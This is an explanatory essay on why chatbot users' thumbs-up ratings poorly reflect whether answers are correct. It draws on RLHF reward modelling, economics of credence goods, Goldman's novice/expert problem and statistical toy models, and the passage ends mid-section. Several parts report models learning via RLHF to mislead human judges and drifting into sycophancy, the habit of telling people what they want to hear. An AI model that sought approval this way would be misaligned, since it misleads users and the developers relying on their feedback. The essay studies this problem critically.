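# Why people asking a chatbot a question are poorly placed to judge the answer

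## What does a user's rating of a chatbot answer record?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI let people rate an answer as soon as they have read it, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under the text. Developers use these ratings to compare versions of a model and sometimes to train it. Both uses assume that people tend to approve good answers and reject bad ones. That assumption is fairly safe when "good" means friendly or clear, but when it means correct, the assumption depends largely on whether the user could tell if the answer was right.

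Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot fluently replies that ibuprofen is a common painkiller, that 400 mg is a normal dose, and that he should take it with food. He is relieved and gives the reply a thumbs-up, but it is wrong. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen et al., 2026) points out that this dose is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone on warfarin. The man asked because he didn't know this, so he couldn't tell that the reply was wrong.

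The man is invented, but chatbots do make this type of mistake. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested eight models, most of them small, on 230 everyday questions about ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol). Each model approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labeling rules prohibit. In answer to a question from Reddit, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The total stays within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit. The test leaves out interactions with prescription drugs, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots get the warfarin question wrong.

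People often ask a chatbot a question because they lack the knowledge they would need to judge the answer. A rating given on the spot may therefore be least informative about correctness on the questions that are hardest for the person asking.

### The signals developers collect

An in-the-moment rating is a thumbs-up, thumbs-down, star or vote that someone gives right after reading an answer, before it has had any consequences. The man on warfarin rates the reply before he swallows the pill. His thumbs-up could mean that the reply was quick, polite or easy to follow, or that it was the answer he was hoping for. A thumbs-down is just as ambiguous, since he might well have given one to a correct reply that told him not to take the ibuprofen and to ring a pharmacist. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of programmers at Google, notes that a correct answer can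 frustrate someone who does not understand it, and that people can be pleased with a plausible answer that contains a subtle mistake.

Many chatbots also have a button that produces a new answer to the same question. Nam and colleagues suggest frequent regeneration as a possible sign of trouble, though this still needs study. People also regenerate because they want a shorter version or a second opinion, or because they disliked what the answer said. For example, someone who shouldn't take ibuprofen might keep regenerating until an answer says they can. The wrong answer would then be recorded as accepted after several correct ones were rejected.

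In a side-by-side vote, the chatbot shows two answers and the person picks one. Seeing both makes it easy to compare tone and length and may expose a disagreement, but it doesn't give the person the knowledge to settle it. If both answers wrongly approve the ibuprofen, the person votes for the better-written one.

A user's next message can also contain feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts this feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, and asking for clarification. Written corrections can be very useful to a developer, but many complaints concern only the person who makes them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the original recipe was not wrong.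 A model used to screen the complaints classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same thing, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications in a sample.

Praise is rarer and harder to read. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), it makes up 1.25% of user messages, which the paper attributes to satisfied people often just leaving. People who have given up also leave. The paper's example of praise is a "thank you" after a reply on how Hinduism differs from Buddhism, presumably from someone who did not already know the difference. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions. Because praise is hard to read, the paper's instructions for scoring those reactions are strict. Thanks for the effort rather than the result, sarcasm, hedging, settling for what one got, silence and moving on without a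 word all count as unclear.

Even people find it hard to tell from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied with a chatbot's answer. When Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) asked annotators at OpenAI to do this for *How People Use ChatGPT*, the annotators' agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated classifier did no better, scoring 0.14 against the annotators' most common label. The annotators did not see the chatbot's answers, partly because judging those can take an expert in the subject. Anyone who reads a thumbs-up as a verdict on correctness assumes that the user can make that judgment.

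### How few answers get a rating, and from whom

There are few figures on how often users rate a chatbot's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest thing to a public rate for a mass-market chatbot. It reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart, which users add by pressing and holding on the message. The hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google developers, all regular users of an internal coding assistant, for nine weeks. The developers gave thumbs ratings to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. Professional programmers at work are not the general public, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a rate for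 ChatGPT or Claude.

Most ratings of ChatGPT and Claude are positive. Chatterji and colleagues report that 86% of ChatGPT ratings are thumbs-up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a share of 79.8% for Claude in a sample of 563,612 rated interactions from Anthropic's records between October 2024 and November 2025. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds it easy to see why frustrated people press thumbs-down, but wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up.

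It does not follow that 86% of answers satisfy people, let alone that 86% are right. Take two made-up cases:

- Sixty percent of answers satisfy. Satisfied people rate 2 answers in 1,000, and dissatisfied people rate 1 in 2,000.
- Ninety-five percent of answers satisfy. Satisfied people rate 1 answer in 1,000, and dissatisfied people rate 3 in 1,000.

Either way, about 86% of the ratings are thumbs-up, so a developer who doesn't know which users leave ratings cannot tell these two products apart. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that the raters in their own data select themselves, and may be more likely to rate interactions that went notably well or badly.

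### Comparing versions and training

An update to a model or its instructions can make the model worse at something it used to do well. Developers call this a regression, and user ratings are one way to catch it. In an A/B test, a developer gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in these tests.

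Ratings are more reliable for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for measuring absolute quality. If the users who leave ratings are always generous, they are generous to both versions, so a sudden drop is still informative. But the comparison can only reflect differences that users notice. If an update gave more wrong answers about drug interactions in the same confident tone as before, the ratings could stay the same.

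Training is the more ambitious use. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it runs roughly as follows.

1. People look at a model's answers and either rate them one at a time or say which of two they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a number, r.
3. The chatbot model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

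Training uses a reward model because people can't rate answers fast enough to keep up. Han and colleagues describe a run of about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, or more than a million examples.

When people compare pairs of answers, developers usually fit the scores r_A and r_B so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give even odds, and the chance of preferring A rises as its score increases relative to B's. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so the reward model can instead predict the chance of a thumbs-up directly, as 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). Han and colleagues trained an equivalent model on a million examples of messages that had or had not received a heart. Lambert infers that OpenAI built something similar for thumbs, which served as an extra reward signal in the April 2025 ChatGPT update that the company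 withdrew within days. Neither formula includes correctness, which affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced the people whose ratings the model learned to predict.

Besides using ratings, developers now reward models for reaching known right answers in fields like mathematics and train them on examples generated from written principles. Sharma and colleagues nonetheless describe human feedback as still central.

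### Correct, approved, and likely to be approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and what score it gets from the stand-in for human approval used in training. The warfarin reply was incorrect, but the man with the bad back approved of it. A reward model trained on ratings from many people like him would give the reply a high score, and that score would accurately predict his thumbs-up.

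In their programming experiment, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they mostly tried a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. For training, the researchers replaced the students with an automatic check of whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. The check's results correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Whether the program was actually correct predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

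Across ten versions of Meta's model, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score and the later change in hearts given by users. The reward model predicted hearts well, but it sometimes scored appropriate refusals lower because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks, including checks of factual accuracy.

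A wrong answer that a judge accepts as right is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that get accepted, which differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user approves every answer, only 5% of the approved answers are wrong, but the false positive rate is 100% and the approvals don't show which answers were wrong. Real judges do better, though not always by much. When Wen and colleagues gave paid readers three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, the readers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers in one set of trials and 46.7% in another, before any training on human approval.

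The evidence from actual users is less direct. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to find rated Claude conversations in which the user seemed to have taken on a false belief from the chatbot. These had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was much lower for conversations that showed signs of regret over an action, where users could see that something had gone wrong.

### Askers, hired raters and experts

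Those paid readers were not users, and people often apply studies of one kind of judge to another. Askers know their own situation and what they wanted, have a stake in the outcome, and rate answers only when they feel like it. Hired raters are paid to judge answers to other people's questions, following guidelines and often under time pressure. Expert reviewers have the knowledge and time to establish whether an answer is right.

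The literature's labels for raters are unhelpful. Han and colleagues use "expert annotators" for people who follow a developer's guidelines, and argue that these people's priorities may differ from those of everyday users. Wen and colleagues also call their time-limited judges experts, but take the right answers for the reading task from other people who had no time limit. A finding that hired raters miss errors does not show that askers miss as many. Askers might miss more, since nobody pays them to look, or fewer, since their own health may be at stake. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, calls the question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers "important and understudied". He suspects that letting the same person do both produces sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

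Expert judgment does not always require a credential. In the painkiller test of Kousar and colleagues, two annotators produced the reference answers using drug labels and a shared set of rules, and they agreed on 222 of the 230 questions. An answer is checkable for a particular asker if that person has the knowledge, tools and time to establish whether it is right. By that standard, anyone who has the packet and reads it closely can check the answers to many of the dosing questions. An asker who does not look is in a different position from one who looks and still cannot tell whether the answer is right.

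## Do people mostly ask chatbots what they cannot check?

The man on warfarin asked about ibuprofen because he didn't know the answer, and he approved the reply for the same reason. Put generally, the argument runs:

1. People tend to ask about things they do not know.
2. Judging whether an answer is right often takes the same knowledge as giving it.
3. People therefore tend to ask questions whose answers they cannot judge.

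This is an argument about selection, and it can hold even for people who know a lot. Imagine a nurse who could judge the answers to 80% of the health questions that occur to her in a year. If someone quizzed her on a random sample of those questions, she would do well. But the questions she types into a chatbot are not a random sample. If she is ten times as likely to ask when she doesn't know the answer, about 71% of what she asks comes from the 20% she can't judge:

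(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71

If she is only twice as likely to ask when she doesn't know the answer, a third of her questions are ones she can't answer. If knowing the answer makes no difference to whether she asks, the share is 20%, the same as in the quiz. These numbers are made up, and the calculation equates not knowing an answer with being unable to judge it, though the two often differ. So the argument depends on how much more often people ask when they don't know the answer, and on how often they can check an answer they couldn't have given.

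### Older forms of the argument

The worry is much older than chatbots. In Plato's *Charmides*, a young man named Charmides has been waking up with headaches, and his guardian Critias suggests that Socrates pretend to know a cure. Socrates tells Charmides that the cure is a certain leaf, but that it works only if one recites a charm while applying it. Charmides offers to write the charm down.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a "science of science", which would let a person tell what he and others know and don't know. Socrates doubts that it would help anyone tell a real doctor from a pretender. A doctor knows about health and disease, so a tester would have to find out whether the man's statements about them are true and whether he treats patients correctly. That requires knowing medicine, so only a doctor can recognize a doctor, just as craftsmen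 can usually recognize only others in their own craft. Socrates imagines how well people would live if no false doctor, pilot or general could go undetected, but he can't find the science that would make this possible.

Socrates' test covers what the doctor says and does, but not what happens to the patient. Someone who knows no medicine can still notice that his headache has gone.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites this passage and takes up a modern version of the problem, in which a novice must choose between two experts who disagree. He defines a novice as someone who has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman is less pessimistic than the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes get useful evidence from the experts' arguments, from how many other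 experts agree, from credentials and other third-party assessments, from signs of bias, and from track records.

It is hard for a novice to judge experts by their arguments. Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. He may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman accepts as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. Quickness and smoothness are much weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Chatbots are quick and smooth on almost any subject, and an asker who gets a single answer doesn't see anyone object to it.

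A second expert's agreement is evidence for the first expert's view only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his word. The same condition applies when someone regenerates a chatbot's answer to see whether it changes. Suppose he thinks the first answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the chatbot repeats itself 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, getting the same answer again should not change his estimate. If it repeats right answers 95% of the time and wrong ones only 50% of the time, a repeat raises the chance that the answer is right to about 66%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50). The person asking seldom knows which of these chatbots he is using.

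Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can take that into account. A chatbot user may know that the developer wants him to come back, or that the model does well on medical exams. But these are reasons to trust all of its medical answers a bit less or a bit more, and they don't help him identify which answer is wrong.

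Goldman's methods are of limited use for rating a chatbot's answers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that Goldman and his successors have novices assess the people testifying instead of the issue, because experts' training gives them such an advantage there. This is sensible for someone deciding whom to believe, but when someone rates a chatbot's answers, the speaker is the same every time. A rater who approves every answer because he has good reason to trust the chatbot doesn't help the developer find the wrong ones.

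Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence may be an expert's track record, which includes the results that Socrates left out. A statement that only experts can judge now (esoteric, in Goldman's terms) may later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who has no idea how to fix an air conditioner can still see that it works after a repair. Luck is a poor explanation for a run of such successes when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. Goldman's overall view is mixed, partly because novices often can't look up an expert's record. A chatbot user can build up a record of the chatbot's answers, but only from those whose results he sees, and he sees them after he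 has had the chance to rate the answer.

### Search, experience and credence

Economists classify products by when the buyer can find out how good they are. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can establish by inspecting the product before buying it, and experience qualities, which the buyer can't establish that way. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't establish even after using them.

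*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical advice, legal advice and several types of repair as the classic examples of credence goods. A patient may know which treatment he received but not whether he needed it or whether a cheaper one would have worked. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that people keep worrying about this after the repair is finished and they have paid.

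Nelson wanted to know what keeps advertisers honest. A shopper can spot a false claim about a dress before buying it. He discovers a false claim about tuna only when he eats it, and his main recourse then is not to buy that brand again. With a credence good, he never learns that he has a reason to switch, so he loses even that recourse.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after reading can reflect only an answer's search qualities, those a person can judge by inspection, such as its length, its tone and whether it dealt with the question. Nelson's terms apply to qualities, so a single answer can have qualities of several kinds. Someone who asks for a bread recipe can see at once whether it is short enough to follow, and he finds out whether it makes good bread when he bakes it. He may never find out if it contains more salt than is wise for his blood pressure.

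Nelson also points out that an advertisement calling Pepto-Bismol the most soothing stomach remedy gives buyers no information, because its makers would have an incentive to say so even if it were the least soothing. A chatbot's confident tone is similarly uninformative if the chatbot sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

### How much of chatbot use is asking?

The best public evidence on whether people use chatbots to find out what they don't know comes from ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, sampled one message from each, and had a model classify it. They count a message as asking if it seeks information or advice, as doing if it requests a piece of output such as an email or some code, and as expressing if it does neither. Over the whole period, asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. The mix changed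 considerably over the year:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | about 46% | 51.6% |
| Doing | about 46% | 34.6% |
| Expressing | just under 8% | 13.8% |
| *By topic:* | | |
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, health, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Seeking information (facts, products, recipes) | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Technical help (programming, calculation, data analysis) | 12% | about 5% |
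| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarize text that they supply. If that proportion held in mid-2025, such requests made up about 16% of all messages, and requests for new text about 8%.

At work the order is reversed, with doing at about 56% of messages and asking at 35%. But work accounted for only 27% of messages in June 2025, and OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the split between work and other use on consumer accounts continued to follow past trends. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) found that people are more than twice as likely to request output at work as outside it, while asking remains the largest category outside work. All these figures are for accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out company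 accounts and the coding agent Codex probably understates business and technical use.

Chatbot use varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a separate study despite its title, found that information seeking had declined modestly in those countries and that requests for tasks had not grown. Expressive conversations had grown to roughly a fifth of the total in each. The selection argument largely doesn't apply to these conversations, since someone telling a chatbot about a bad day isn't asking for an answer that could be right or wrong.

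About half of ChatGPT messages seek information or advice, but that doesn't show that half come from people who can't judge the reply, because many people ask about their own field. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help made up 37% of the work messages of people in computer-related jobs, 16% of those of engineers and scientists, and only about 8% in other occupations. People in computer-related jobs also sought information or advice in 47% of their work messages, compared with 32% for people in nonprofessional jobs. A programmer who has forgotten the name of a function still knows a great deal that will help her judge the answer.

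Students come closer to asking what they cannot check. Tutoring and teaching make up about a tenth of all ChatGPT messages. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a collection of students' prompts in which the most common category was information seeking, with questions such as "what is a multiplexer" and "Can you explain bernoulli random variables?" A student who has to ask what a multiplexer is will probably not notice a subtle mistake in the explanation. But the category also includes requests to validate something, and a student who asks for that already has some view of the matter.

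People who ask a chatbot to produce something may also be unable to judge the result. Chatterji and colleagues count translation as modifying the user's own text, but someone who has a letter translated into Japanese may not be able to read the translation. Someone who wants a summary of a long report because he hasn't read it can't tell what the summary left out, and someone who doesn't program has the same difficulty with code. The selection argument therefore also applies to the doing category, and the split between asking and doing is only a rough guide to how many answers people can check.

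### When checking is easier than answering

Some answers are easier to check than to produce. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer 83 × 97 in a few seconds. A person with a word on the tip of his tongue recognizes it as soon as he sees it. Someone who couldn't have written a spreadsheet formula can test it by comparing its total with one he has worked out by hand. The owner of Goldman's air conditioner can also check the advice he gets, but only after the repair.

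In all these cases the asker lacks the answer but has something to test it against. This is a serious objection to the claim that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. It also explains why people can sensibly ask chatbots for so much work they couldn't have done themselves.

The objection is strongest for answers the asker can try out, and much weaker for answers that amount to an assurance that nothing is wrong. Confirming that a program has no security holes takes far more than confirming that it runs. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment could run the programs and still misjudged some of them.

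The reply about ibuprofen was of this harder kind. A novice usually finds it hard to know what an answer should have contained, even when its contents are easy to check. The man could have confirmed everything in the reply about the normal use of ibuprofen, but it didn't mention warfarin. A pharmacist would have quickly warned him about taking the two together, and he might have found the same warning in the packet leaflet, but he would have needed some reason to wonder about the combination.

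If people notice some kinds of failure more readily than others, they should react more harshly where failures are easy to see. There is some sign of this in data from Chatterji and colleagues, who used a classifier to score ChatGPT users' reactions from their next messages. Good reactions outnumbered bad ones by only 1.7 to 1 for multimedia and 2.7 to 1 for technical help, where people can often see that a picture is wrong or that code has crashed. The ratio was above 7 to 1 for self-expression, and messages classed as "asking" did substantially better than those classed as "doing". This pattern fits the selection argument but does little to establish it, because ChatGPT may have been worse at pictures and code than at other things in 2024 and 2025, and the classifier agreed only weakly with human judges.

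### Finding out at once, later or never

The economists' categories and Goldman's point about time both suggest sorting questions by when, if ever, the asker can find out whether the answer was right.

People can check some answers immediately. Suppose a man writing to a friend can't remember the word for a speech praising someone who has died. The chatbot replies "eulogy", and he recognizes the word at once. If it had replied "elegy", which is a mournful poem, he would probably have rejected it. His thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer was right, but not perfect, since a man who confused the two words would have approved the wrong one. Much editing is also easy to check, because someone who asks for a shorter version of his own email can see that it is shorter and still makes his point.

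Users can check other answers only later, by their results. Suppose a woman's air conditioner is blowing warm air, and a chatbot tells her to clean the filter. She gives the answer a thumbs-up because the instructions are clear, then cleans the filter and finds that evening that the air is still warm. The developer has a record of a satisfied user, but she would give a different and more useful rating if someone asked her the next day.

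Results can mislead as well. Goldman says that novices can verify a treatment by watching the system return to normal faster than untreated systems do, and that comparison is essential. Air conditioners seldom repair themselves, so if the woman's had started to cool again, she would have had good reason to credit the advice. But colds go away by themselves, so almost any advice about a cold will seem to work. Being misled is more dangerous for the man on warfarin. If he takes the ibuprofen and bleeds, he may learn that the answer was wrong, but if nothing happens, he is likely to conclude that it was right and take ibuprofen again.

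There are also some answers that the asker can never check. Suppose a daily pill would reduce a woman's chance of having a stroke in the next ten years from 4% to 3%, but a chatbot wrongly tells her it would make no difference. If a hundred women in her position get this answer and skip the pill, on average 96 of them will have no stroke and no reason to doubt the answer. Four will have one, but three of those would have had it even with the pill, and nobody can tell which three. A researcher with records on many thousands of patients could detect the effect of the bad advice, but the woman herself couldn't, either when she reads the answer or ten years later.

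The same question can fall into different groups for different people. A lawyer can see at once that a chatbot has misdescribed a clause in a lease, while a tenant might find out only if the clause ends up in court, which most clauses never do. Small differences in the request also matter. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate their topics with two requests a runner might make, one for the Boston Marathon qualifying times and one for a personalized workout plan. She can check the qualifying times on the race's website in a minute. The plan takes months to try, and even if she runs well afterward, she won't know whether another plan would have worked better.

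None of these usage studies recorded what people knew before they asked, so there is no figure for the share of questions that askers can't check. Such questions probably don't make up most of ChatGPT use, because nearly half of messages in mid-2025 were requests for output or weren't requests at all, and many of the remaining questions had answers that the asker could look up, recognize or try out. It is well supported, though, that people ask more often about what they don't know, so their questions include more that they can't check than a random set would. The effect is probably strongest for advice in unfamiliar fields, especially when the danger is something the answer leaves out or a harm that may never be traced to it. It is weakest when people are working on their own text or in their own field. An overall approval rate combines these cases, so it can include both an informed rating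 of an edited email and a thumbs-up from someone who couldn't have known that his painkiller was dangerous.

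## How much can a rating tell when the rater cannot check?

When some raters can check an answer and others can't, the second group's ratings dilute the information in the first group's. A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates by how much.

Suppose a share c of askers can check the answer they get, and do so. They approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The other askers go by things like tone and clarity, and approve 80% of answers whether they are right or wrong. Everyone leaves a rating. Then:

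- approval of right answers = 0.9c + 0.8(1 − c) = 0.8 + 0.1c
- approval of wrong answers = 0.1c + 0.8(1 − c) = 0.8 − 0.7c
- the gap between them = 0.8c

Raters who cannot check add the same amount to both lines, so the gap between the lines depends only on how many people can check. The table compares a topic where 90% of askers can check, perhaps edits to their own emails, with one where only 10% can, perhaps drug interactions. For both topics, 60% of the chatbot's answers are right.

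| | 90% can check | 10% can check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of right answers | 89% | 81% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 17% | 73% |
| Gap | 72 points | 8 points |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 89% | 62% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is wrong | 83% | 49% |

The fourth row comes from Bayes' rule. In the first topic it is (0.6 × 0.89) / (0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.17) ≈ 0.89. The chance that the answer was right was 60% before anyone rated it, so a thumbs-up raises that chance by 29 percentage points in the first topic and by about two in the second. A thumbs-down is a little more informative in the second topic, raising the chance that the answer is wrong from 40% to 49%.

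### Comparing two versions

If an update cuts accuracy from 60% to 40%, approval falls by 0.2 times the gap in approval between correct and incorrect answers. That is a drop of 14.4 percentage points where most people can check the answer and 1.6 points where few can.

To notice a fall, a developer needs enough ratings to tell it from chance. A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and catches a real change of the expected size 80% of the time. If approval is p₁ before the update and p₂ after it, the number of ratings needed for each version is roughly

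7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

That comes to about 185 ratings per version in the first topic and about 10,900 in the second. If one message in a thousand gets a rating, which is about how often Meta AI's users leave a heart, the developer needs about 185,000 messages per version in the first case and almost 11 million in the second. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many for its chatbot as a whole, but would struggle to collect that many about warfarin.

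Even unlimited traffic may not be enough to reveal the errors. Suppose the same update also makes the answers more pleasant to read, and blind approval rises from 80% to 82%. That takes only one blind rater in fifty changing their mind. If 10% of raters can check, the nicer style adds 1.8 points, more than the 1.6 points lost through the errors. Approval rises from 77.8% to 78.0%, although a third of the answers that used to be right are now wrong. If 90% can check, the style adds only 0.2 points, and the fall in approval is still obvious.

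### Noise and bias

Ratings can mislead through noise or through bias. Noise is chance variation, such as a user tapping the wrong button or an unusually critical group of users on one day, and it averages out as ratings accumulate. When approval is near 78%, the typical chance error is about 4 points with 100 ratings, 0.4 points with 10,000 and 0.04 points with a million. Bias pushes ratings in the same direction every time, so even a million ratings would not remove the 1.8 points that come from style.

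More data can make the problem worse. With 10,900 ratings per version, the developer would probably see no clear difference between the old version and the nicer but less accurate one. With about 680,000, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise of 0.2 points. If it did, the developer would conclude with statistical confidence that the update was an improvement.

Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* describes the same problem in election surveys. If the people who answered differed very slightly from those who didn't, responses from 2.3 million Americans, about 1% of eligible voters, would measure support for Donald Trump about as accurately as a truly random sample of 400 people. "The more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," Meng writes. Chatbot ratings also come from people who choose to give them.

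The kind of error in a set of ratings can be hard to identify from the ratings alone. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at inconsistent annotators in two datasets of human feedback. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If their inconsistency were only noise, removing them should have changed the averages very little. The annotators were judging harm, so the figures can't be applied to factual questions, but they are a warning against assuming that messy ratings will average out.

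Bias also survives training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that even with unlimited data, which removes noise, a reward model still learns a systematic bias in people's preferences. In the toy model, where 10% of raters can check, a reward model would score a wrong answer above a right one if the wrong answer's style raised approval among raters who can't check by nine points, but no style could do this if 90% could check. The usual formula for learning from preferences assumes that all raters judge in the same way, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that they differ in expertise and attention. A reward model built on that formula therefore can't give extra weight to the informed 10%.

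### Correcting for the bias

If a developer knew how often people approve right and wrong answers, it could work backward from approval to accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this for AI systems that grade other systems' answers, using a formula from 1978. The algebra is the same for human judges:

accuracy = (overall approval − approval of wrong answers) / (approval of right answers − approval of wrong answers)

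When 10% of raters can check, this gives (0.778 − 0.73) / 0.08 = 60%, the correct figure. But the developer can learn the two approval rates only from a sample of answers already sorted into right and wrong, so the correction still requires the experts that the ratings were supposed to replace, though perhaps fewer of them.

The formula is also sensitive to small errors because it divides by the gap from the toy model, which statisticians call Youden's J. When J is 0.08, a one-point error in approval becomes a 12.5-point error in estimated accuracy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns in particular against measuring the approval rates on one model and reusing them for another. For the nicer but less accurate update, the old rates give an estimated accuracy of (0.780 − 0.73) / 0.08 = 62.5%, when the true figure is 40%.

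Fiedler found a real case of this when AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. A correction that used the same rates for both models confidently favored the less accurate one. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Fiedler advises checking whether J differs between models before sharing rates, but calls this check necessary, not sufficient. The toy update would pass it, because the new style raises approval of right and wrong answers equally and leaves J at 0.08.

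### Would a majority vote help?

Whether combining many ratings makes them more reliable depends on how often each rater is right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For example, if each of 101 raters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

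Although the raters in the toy model seem to be on the safe side of that line, pooling their ratings would barely help. Where 10% can check, a rater's thumb matches the truth about 59% of the time. A majority of 101 independent raters of that quality would be correct about 97% of the time, but a majority of these raters would be correct no more than 60% of the time. Wrong answers get 73% approval and right answers 81%, so the majority approves almost every answer and is correct only when the answer happens to be right.

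Condorcet's theorem fails here because the raters' errors aren't independent. People who rate the same wrong answer all see the same confident tone and the same missing warning. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these shared influences common causes, and explains that voters who are competent on average can still be wrong more often than right in misleading cases. In a more realistic version of the theorem, adding voters still helps, but even an enormous group can be right no more often than the circumstances lead most people to the right answer.

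The percentage of raters who approve of an answer contains more information than the majority verdict. With a few hundred ratings of the same answer, a developer could often tell 73% approval from 81%. But the higher figure is evidence that an answer is correct only if raters who cannot check approve of every answer at the same rate, and a charming wrong answer might well get 81%. Most chatbot answers also have only one reader, so they cannot collect hundreds of ratings.

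### Hard for the asker, hard for the chatbot

A question can be hard for the asker, because he can't check the answer, or for the chatbot, because it is likely to get the answer wrong. The toy model describes the first with the share c and the second with accuracy, and so far it has let them vary separately.

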